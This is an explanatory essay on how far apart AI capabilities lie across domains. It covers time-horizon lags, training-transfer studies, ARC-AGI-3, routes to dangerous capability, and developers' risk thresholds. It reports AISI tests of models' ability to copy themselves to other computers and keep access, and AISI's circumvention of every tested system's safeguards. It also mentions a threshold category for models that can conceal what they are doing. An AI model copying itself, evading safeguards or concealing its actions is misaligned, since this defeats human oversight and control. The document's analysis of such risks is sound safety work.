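A very large difference in ability can therefore mean a delay of only a few years. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At four months per doubling, each factor of ten adds about 13 months, so a domain that is a thousand times behind would reach today's software horizon in 3.3 years. Someone who knew only that AI could do a week of programming but only about two and a half minutes of work in that domain would probably guess a much longer delay.

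Errors in the horizons change the lag relatively little because the formula uses a logarithm. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's software data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that happened in only one of two domains, the lag would change by 1.2 doublings, or about five months. Very long horizons are less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress.

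Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In early 2025, computer-use horizons were a few minutes or less, just below or within the easy 2-to-30-minute range. If computer use follows the same curve, up to four of its 6.6 doublings could come quickly, and the lag would be shorter than two years.

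The gap between test tasks and real work can be as wide as the gap between domains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If all these horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the internal ones would lag the projections by about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the lag was increasing and this calculation would underestimate it.

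The models scored zero on designing useful evaluations, so there is no ratio or growth rate yet for a formula to use in estimating the lag. Such skills could be a few months or many years behind software.

A steady lag between software and computer use is also compatible with both of Epoch AI's worlds. The two horizons would grow in parallel if one ability drove both and computer use had started lower, or if developers paid separately for equally fast progress in each. The lag would differ between the two worlds if AI began to speed up its own development. If a shared ability improved five times as fast and the doubling time in both domains fell to a fifth, a 27-month lag would shrink to about five months. If only software sped up, computer use would still need 27 months to reach today's software horizon, and by then software would be much further ahead than it is now.

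## What training in one domain does for others

A training experiment can distinguish one shared ability from many abilities that developers improve in parallel, which benchmark correlations can't do. If researchers train a model only on maths and it gets better at coding, the maths training must have caused the improvement, because nothing else changed.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose researchers train three identical copies of a model, one on maths, one on coding and one on law, using the same method and amount of training. They leave a fourth copy as it is, then test all four on all three subjects. The maths copy's gain in coding over the fourth copy, compared with the coding copy's gain, shows how much of the benefit of coding training can come from maths training instead.

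That share of the benefit differs from carry-over, T, which measures saved training rather than points. Suppose 1,000 coding problems raise the coding score from 40 to 60, while maths practice raises it to 50, half the gain. If the coding copy took 500 problems to reach 50, maths practice saved roughly 500 of the 1,000 problems, and T is about 0.5. But if the early points were easy and the coding copy reached 50 after 100 problems, T is only about 0.1. To measure T properly, the researchers would have to train the maths copy on coding as well and count the problems it needed to reach 60.

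Most recent experiments report only scores. They also start with models already trained on a lot of text about every subject involved, so they measure the effect of extra training rather than how much training it takes to learn a subject from scratch.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems, using RL that rewarded correct final answers. Its average on four maths tests rose from 27.7 to 53.8. On four tests of other reasoning, covering science, coding, planning and medicine, its average rose from 30.2 to 51.0. (The paper prints 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

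About two-thirds of that second rise came from the planning test, where the score went from 10.7 to 65.4. Every version of the model that Huan and colleagues trained, by whatever method, scored above 65 on this test, so the model may mostly have learned to put its answers in the expected format. Without the planning test, the average still rose from 36.6 to 46.2. The coding score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, even though the training included no coding problems.

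In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result from a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained three copies on 40,000 problems each, one in maths, one in coding and one in other subjects that rely on knowledge. The maths copy gained 3.1 points on maths and lost 1.8 points on everything else combined. It improved at coding but got worse at a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. The gap between maths and everything else widened as training went on.

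The loss outside maths wasn't universal. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.5 points on maths and 1.4 elsewhere. Their third copy is hard to interpret because it got better at maths but worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects it was trained on. They suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the more formal kind. The training problems may also have been a poor match for the tests, and if training fails in its own domain, we can't use it to judge how far away other domains are.

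The two studies' results may differ partly because they started with different kinds of models. Hu and colleagues used a small model that had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while Huan and colleagues used a base model. If maths training mainly teaches a model to work through problems step by step, a base model would improve in many subjects, while a model that already did this would gain little outside maths.

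### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, came closer to the ideal design. For each of six domains, they used RL to train a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from that domain. They did this with Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and found similar patterns at both sizes.

The model improved at maths, coding and science even when the training came from another domain. It improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables mainly when it was trained on them directly. Training in other domains helped much more on easy maths and coding tests than on harder ones.

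Transfer failed most clearly on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver has to combine clues such as who lives next to whom. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on maths scored 1% or less. Guru-7B, which Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including Zebra puzzles, scored 39%. Maths-trained models more than four times as large still scored only about 1%. People tend to think of maths and logic puzzles as closely related, so the names of subjects can be a poor guide to the distance between them.

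The choice of training problems within one domain also affected performance in others. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder maths problems, the model's score on AIME, a difficult contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. There may be no single figure for the distance from maths to coding, even for one model and one training method.

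Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better, so one model could learn all six skills without much interference. But someone still had to collect problems for the three domains that gained little from training on the others. A developer can therefore build a broad model this way even if the domains are far apart.

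Transfer is also lopsided. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained in one of four areas and tested in another. Nine of the twelve pairs improved on the untrained model. Training on maths helped the other areas most, but maths gained the least from training on them. Database queries were the most isolated area.

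### From checkable answers to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions between maths and open-ended conversation. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base in each domain, using the same RL algorithm and 5,000 prompts per copy. A program checked the maths copy's final answers. A computer can't check open-ended conversation this way, so a second model, trained on human preferences, scored the conversation copy's replies without access to a correct answer.

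The last column of the table shows the gain from training in the other domain as a share of the gain from direct training. Another AI model judged the responses in the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Test | Before training | Maths copy | Conversation copy | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 0.93 |
| AIME (harder maths) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.61 |
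| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 |
| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 |

So practice at conversation helped almost as much with ordinary maths problems as practice at maths did. The reverse effect was weaker, though a share of 0.45 to 0.71 is still large. The conversation prompts covered many subjects, so some may have been close to maths or coding.

The shares of the gain overstate how much conversation training the maths training could replace. A copy trained on only 1,000 conversation prompts scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, while one trained on 5,000 maths prompts scored 29.9. By that measure, the maths training was worth less than a fifth of the conversation training, even though it produced nearly half the gain.

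Yin and colleagues also trained a copy on maths and then on conversation, which is the order that carry-over requires. After 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 conversation prompts, it scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval. A copy with conversation training alone would have needed only about 3,300 prompts to score that much, judging by its scores of 46.4 after 3,000 and 61.2 after 5,000. This gives

T = 1 − 5,000/3,300 ≈ −0.5

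so on this test the maths training got in the way. On Arena-Hard, the same copy scored 80.3, slightly better than the 79.4 from conversation training alone. Results this inconsistent can't support a precise estimate, but they do show that a model can gain many points from a neighbouring domain and still have as much left to learn as before.

Part of the distance came from the reward, not the subject. When Yin and colleagues kept the same questions, drawn from many academic subjects, but replaced the answer-checker with the preference model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 35.1 to 47.8. An answer-checker gives no credit for clear or helpful explanations, so it doesn't train a model to write them.

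### Reinforcement learning and worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to RL, trains a model to reproduce worked examples, usually from people or a stronger model, whereas RL trains it on its own attempts. Huan and colleagues compared the two methods on the same maths problems, using a larger Qwen model's solutions as the worked examples.

Both methods improved maths scores, to an average of 53.8 with RL and 49.8 with the better set of worked examples. Again leaving out the planning test, the average for other reasoning rose by 9.5 points with RL and by about 1 with the worked examples. On tests that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with RL but fell to 21.1 with the worked examples.

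A likely explanation is that RL changes the model less than training on worked examples does. Huan and colleagues measured the change by checking how often the trained model chose words that the original model would have ranked lower. In the answer to one algebra puzzle, 15 tokens had shifted after RL and 390 after training on worked examples. The model trained on worked examples had picked up its teacher's mannerisms, including frequent use of "wait" and "alternatively", and used them even when asked to write a resignation email.

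Training on worked examples sometimes transfers well. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by RL. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation, and RL added only another 10 points, although the paper credits the RL stage with the transfer to other maths tests.

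The quality of the examples also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 sample conversations, it got worse at conversation itself, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6. So some of RL's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with training on poor examples. For a forecaster, the contrast mainly shows that two developers could train on the same subject and see opposite effects on other subjects.

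### New skill, or knowledge already there

Training a model in one domain might teach it something that helps in another, or it might only teach the model to use what it learned in pretraining.

Some of the gains are too large to be new knowledge, given how little training produced them. When Yin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on five thousand conversation prompts, its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 32.9 to 90.2. Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement, at least in maths, where they found that the smaller models made fewer reasoning errors after training.

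Researchers try to separate the two explanations by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. Over 64 attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%

If RL raises a model's single-attempt success rate to 50%, the model looks far more capable, although the base model could usually find the solution too over many attempts. In earlier work, Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models lose their advantage over base models when both get enough attempts, and concluded that RL was making existing abilities more reliable.

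Cheng and colleagues found that this holds for only some tasks. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage at 64 attempts, but the larger one kept it throughout. On Zebra puzzles, which were probably rare in the original training text, both models learned to solve puzzles that their base models could not. The result also depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers, so the method is only a rough guide.

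This fits the pattern across the six domains. Maths, coding and science were common in the pretraining text and improved with almost any training, while the less familiar domains needed training of their own. If exposure in pretraining explains the difference, the experiments overstate how well skills will carry over to work that people rarely write down. The models were also a narrow sample, mostly versions of Qwen, which Cheng and colleagues say responds unusually well to weak training signals, including random rewards.

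Training may teach a model working habits that are useful in many domains, even when it adds no new knowledge. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks they tried. On one, whose projects were far longer than any in its training, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1 before training.

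Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It tended to forget a requirement, break something that used to work, or check only the cases it had thought of. After training it made these mistakes less often, which Mehta and colleagues describe as learning "a way of finishing work". They also cite their group's earlier experiment, in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. All three work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that a small set of tasks can produce large gains. Still, checking one's work is useful in nearly every job, and people who expect short distances between domains have this kind of shared subproblem in mind.

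### Scientific reasoning and scientific forecasting

Knowing a subject well does not seem to give a model every skill related to it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested six models on questions based on 4,760 real scientific advances. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when it had to pick the method behind an advance from four plausible options. When it had to predict whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by answering "no" to every question.

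The models also tended to expect advances later than they came, by nine and a half months on average for GPT-5.4. Letting models search for material from before their training ended improved their forecasts but didn't fix them.

Poor foresight can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances published before its training ended, scoring about 50%. Many of the false predictions differed from true ones by a technical detail, such as whether a drug prolonged the effect of an opioid, so the questions may have tested memory for details as much as judgement about the future. Human experts might find them almost as hard. Wu and colleagues also didn't train any models. Forecasting lagged behind scientific reasoning in the models they tested, but a modest amount of practice at forecasting might have closed the gap.

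### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Researchers can give a model tasks meant to be new to it, instead of measuring transfer from one known domain to another. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The games use no words or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. A game was included only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it on their first encounter.

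The designers used a rule to keep the games distinct. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. This is a practical measure of domain distance, based on how much of one solution can serve as part of another.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a typical person. For each completed level it is

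(human moves / AI moves)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. Twice as many moves as a person earns 25%, and four times as many earns about 6%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number, so anything slower earns nothing. Steady progress in learning speed can therefore look like a jump in the score.

Moves include those a player makes while working out the rules, so the score comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring how much effort it takes to learn a new domain, given what the player already knew.

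In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the score was low largely because this setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a standard setup that let it keep written notes, and 99.9% on one that also kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it also became the first model to reach 100%, which it did on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

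The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the September score to the software around the model. But that software only managed the model's memory and contained no hints about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly. The gap of about 30 points in November shows that OpenAI's model still relied on its developer's memory system, but both scores are far above anything from March.

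With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes on how each game worked and planned from them. This is strong evidence against the view that AI can learn only from thousands of examples, at least for games like these. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 to pay a person to try one. The score also doesn't measure how much thinking happens between moves.

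It is unclear how new the games were to the model. The test games are private, but ARC Prize published 25 similar ones, and a developer could generate thousands more and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering for colours even though its instructions never mentioned it. There is no comparable evidence about Astra, but outsiders can't inspect its training data.

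A system built for ARC-AGI-3 can score in the seventies without being good at much else. A small open model from Tufa Labs, which plays by writing and running Python, won ARC Prize's first interim award for the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs later won the full competition with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 70.3%, because the competition used different private games and rules.

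Even a model with no special preparation would have shown only that it can learn one kind of task quickly. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the player learns immediately when a level is won. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects such models to do best where answers can be checked. ARC Prize likewise says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that high scores on earlier versions of the test were a poor guide to which models people preferred or which did better at practical tasks.

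OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty by training a version of Astra without any similar games and testing it again. If the score held up, the model would have a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules. If the score collapsed, the result would still matter for takeoff, because it would mean developers needed only about six months to take AI from almost nothing to better than most people in a new domain, once they had examples to copy and a computer to check the answers.

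## Which skills make a system dangerous, and how close together they lie

An AI becomes dangerous when it has every skill needed for some particular way of causing serious harm. Learning a new kind of puzzle game within months is impressive, but it doesn't make an AI dangerous. An AI can become dangerous long before it is good at everything, so predicting when AI will be broadly capable is different from predicting when it will be dangerous.

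### Dating danger

Call each way of causing serious harm a route. A route opens when the last of its required skills arrives, and danger begins when the first route opens:

date of danger = minimum over routes of (maximum over each route's skills of the arrival date)

Suppose route A needs skills that AI reaches in years 3, 5 and 10, and route B needs skills that it reaches in years 3 and 6. AI can take route B in year 6 and route A in year 10, so it becomes dangerous in year 6. That is three years after it reaches the first skill and four years before it has them all, so anyone who waited for broad ability before taking precautions would be four years late.

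If AI instead reaches all of these skills between years 5 and 5.5, danger begins by year 5.5. The date of danger may have moved by only six months, but the warning time for preparing shrinks from three years to half a year at most.

The rule also shows which delays would help. In the first version, holding back the year-10 skill for another twenty years would not delay the danger. Keeping AI from ever learning the year-6 skill would delay it only until year 10, when route A opened.

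Short distances between domains don't always make early danger more likely. Suppose a route needs three skills, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they arrive independently, the chance that the route is open by then is 12.5%. If one shared ability brings all three at once, it is 50%. But suppose there are ten routes, each with three skills of its own. If all thirty skills arrive independently, the chance that at least one route is open is

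1 − (1 − 0.125)^10 ≈ 74%

If all thirty arrive together, the chance is still 50%. With these invented numbers, short distances make danger by 2030 more likely if there are five routes or fewer, and less likely if there are six or more. Short distances also open every route at once. Long distances make danger spread more gradually but don't necessarily delay its start, as with the first superhuman skill in the toy growth model.

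People can supply some of the skills a route requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 defines two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. In both cases, the AI needs only the skills its users lack. An AI acting without human help would need every skill the route requires, so routes that involve human misuse will usually become possible first.

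The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured progress toward one thing an AI might do on its own, which is to copy itself to other computers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate on simplified versions of the necessary tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, which were obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and to keep their access. AISI had no evidence of a model trying any of this spontaneously.

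An average of 60% can hide a missing skill. A model that succeeded at four stages 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% of the time would average 60%, but it would get through all four only about 9% of the time. Perfecting the first stage would raise that to just under 10%, while bringing the last stage up to 90% instead would raise it to about 26%.

### Predicting, planning and understanding people

One proposal for safe AI is to build an oracle, which only answers questions or makes predictions. The proposal relies on a long distance between predicting and pursuing goals in the world, which is thought to take far more abilities. If the two are close, somebody could turn an excellent oracle into an agent within weeks, so a forecaster should expect every route to danger that requires action to open soon after the oracle arrives. If they are far apart, that step could take years, and people could use the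 oracle to prepare.

Language models began as predictors of text, so their history is some evidence about this distance. Developers turned them into agents partly by adding software that lets them use tools and break up tasks. AISI found that in late 2024 the best software of this kind raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40%, compared with a minimal version. Getting a predictor to act at all was therefore fairly easy and took little redesign, but getting it to act well took longer and required much learning. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

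Another proposal is an AI that only drafts plans for people to carry out. If planning is close to acting alone, a superhuman agent will soon follow a superhuman planner, but if the two skills are far apart, people could use the planner for years before any AI could carry out such plans without them. The distance matters much less for misuse, because people who follow a harmful plan supply the missing skill themselves. In one AISI study, people without scientific training who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with those who used only the internet.

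In a milder version, a human approves each action. Such an assistant already acts, so its owner can remove the approval step without training it further. But it may still be unable to notice and recover from mistakes that the human used to catch.

A small experiment with a harmless task suggests that this ability can lag well behind knowledge. Anthropic gave AI models 24 hours and $10,000 to run a project designing 30 proteins that would attach to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time, delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck verifying its own work. On Anthropic's shorter biology tests, Opus 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Three runs can't establish much, but they show that two models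 with similar test scores in a subject can differ greatly in what they can do in it on their own.

The third contested pair is engineering and human psychology. If the domains are far apart, an AI can't carry out plans that depend on deceiving people until developers deliberately teach it about people, however good its engineering becomes. If they are close, it could become able to carry out such plans soon after it becomes good at engineering.

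Today's models learn from human writing, so they pick up a lot of psychology even if their developers only want an engineer. But knowing about people is different from influencing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model beat all others on a demanding test of software engineering. In Anthropic's tests, though, a version without safeguards remained well below the ability needed to run a political or commercial influence campaign autonomously. A campaign also requires sustained independent work, so this result may not show that skill at engineering and skill at influence are far apart. The model may have failed because it couldn't sustain the work, as in the protein project, rather than because it understood people badly.

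### Coding and hacking

Developers want AI that can write and repair software, but they don't want criminals to use it to break into computers. The distance between those skills became a practical question in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have this ability. They say it came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing security flaws. In one experiment, the previous model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

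Independent tests confirmed that the gain was large. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeds at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those tasks test skills in isolation. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't extend to well-protected networks.

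When a task has many steps, a small general improvement can produce a large jump in how often a system completes it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, since 0.963^32 ≈ 0.3. Opus 5 later finished the same simulation in 8 of 10 attempts, which would require about 99.3%. That gain of three percentage points per step would be hard to notice in a test of single steps.

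An attack also requires two different skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Exploitation was thus the last skill to arrive, and a forecast based on how well models found flaws would have dated the combination too early.

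AISI's results in other domains show how unevenly the dangerous skills had developed up to 2025.

| Domain | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | First better than PhD biologists in early 2024 | Up to 60% better than them |
| Hacking, apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% success |
| Hacking, expert level | No success | First successes |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success |

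Hacking and software engineering improved at a similar pace, as Carlini and colleagues' explanation would predict. Biology was well ahead of both when judged against human experts, although answering a question is easier than completing a task. Hacking has since improved faster. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

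As with other test scores, two skills improving together doesn't show whether one drives the other. Opus 5 is better evidence because Anthropic intentionally avoided training both it and the preceding model, Opus 4.8, on hacking tasks, yet Opus 5 was substantially better at them. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 Opus 5 closed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
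|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Complete exploits for Firefox flaws | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Multi-stage operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Finding flaws seems very close to ordinary coding, which makes sense because programmers spend much of their time looking for mistakes. Exploiting them is further away. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a statistical tie, so a forecaster who knew only their general ability would have expected them to be equally dangerous.

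The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Anthropic didn't train a second version of Opus 5 on hacking. Nobody can say how much direct practice would have added. A model trained without hacking tasks also still learns about security from web pages and from fixing ordinary bugs. The results show that hacking is close to coding for a system with that background knowledge, which commercial models have.

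Anthropic also published AISI's findings on Opus 5. In AISI's simulated networks, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, despite being much worse at writing difficult exploits. Those networks have common weaknesses such as outdated software and configuration errors, so an attacker doesn't need the rarest skills. Opus 5's relative weakness at exploitation may keep it from breaking into hardened targets, but AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it had access.

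Anthropic has tried to increase the distance. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability during training. Zvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar at hacking. Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's hacking tests, and Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.8. A developer may be able to hold one skill back for a generation, but it is unclear how much Anthropic's efforts contributed or what it gave up by making them.

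The alternative is to leave the skill in place and block its use. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while only a few trusted partners can use Mythos 5. When a system like Fable 5 becomes dangerous depends on how long its safeguards hold. By late 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but doing so was getting harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of a system released six months later.

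Safeguards also protect only the models that have them, and users can easily remove them from a model whose weights are public. AISI estimated that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, a perfect safeguard on the leading model would provide roughly that much extra time.

### What separate thresholds assume about distance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has its own levels, including "High" and, above it, "Critical", and reaching one triggers additional safeguards. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. This approach assumes that a model can cross one threshold well before the others, giving the developer time to notice and respond to each, and that the skills needed for any one route to harm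 fall mostly within a single category.

OpenAI's models have crossed its thresholds for different skills at different times. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), ChatGPT Agent reached High for biology in July 2025, while in December OpenAI was still warning that its next models might do so for cybersecurity. OpenAI later treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in both but not in self-improvement. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical for cybersecurity.

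This sequence is only weak evidence that the domains are far apart. OpenAI sets its High thresholds in biology and cybersecurity where it expects serious harm to become easier, and those points need not be equally difficult to reach. If the company had set the biology threshold higher, a model might have crossed both at the same time.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A model therefore crosses the threshold as soon as it gains one of these abilities, even if it lacks the other.

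Separate thresholds stop giving useful warning when one improvement raises several abilities faster than a developer can respond. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of tests showed significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity, and that on 7 August the company announced it couldn't rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Suppose each new set of safeguards takes four months to build. One team can build them in turn if a model's successors cross thresholds for hacking, biology and AI research a year apart, but it needs to have them ready beforehand if the successors cross all three within two weeks.

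Thresholds can also miss a route that combines categories. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 80 points in each of three skills, and a route requires 60 in each. A model with 70 points in each skill can use the route without crossing a threshold, while a model with 85, 20 and 20 crosses one but can't use the route. Persuasion isn't among the abilities OpenAI tracks, although many routes might need some of it. Anthropic partly covers combinations of skills with a category that isn't tied to a subject. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing.

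Tests of single skills are most useful while models fail them. If a route requires a skill the model lacks, the model can't take that route, whatever else it can do. Once the model passes, the test no longer rules out the route, and passing every test doesn't show that the model could combine the skills. Opus 5 exceeded the level of top human performers on all but two of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research is progressing.

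A model may also be below two thresholds because it lacks the same skill. Anthropic decided that Opus 5 was below CB-2 because of its poor judgement in long, open-ended projects, not because it knew too little biology. It placed the model below the AI research threshold partly because the model was far from able to replace the company's senior researchers, and it found that AI was speeding up engineering work more than research judgement. If biology and AI research are missing the same kind of judgement, one improvement could move a model past both thresholds, even though the subjects are not close. Long projects in harmless subjects, such as the protein-design task, could give earlier warning of this than another exam in either field.

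## How forecasts made from each view have fared

Some predictions based on each view of domain distance are now old enough to check. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate is a good place to start, because they disagreed openly about general intelligence and wrote at length about what they expected to follow from it.

### Checking the debate fifteen years on

In 2023, a reviewer went through about 700 pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts, live debate and later summaries from 2008 to 2013. Using one collection made it harder to cherry-pick their best or worst predictions. The reviewer looked for questions on which strong evidence had since become available, and mostly for positions that either man had stated more than once. For each question, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

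Five disagreements seemed fairly easy to call.

| Question | Closer to the truth | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of hand-written facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Domain distance |
| Would AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought so | Which technology comes first |
| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who thought so | Whether one project can pull ahead |
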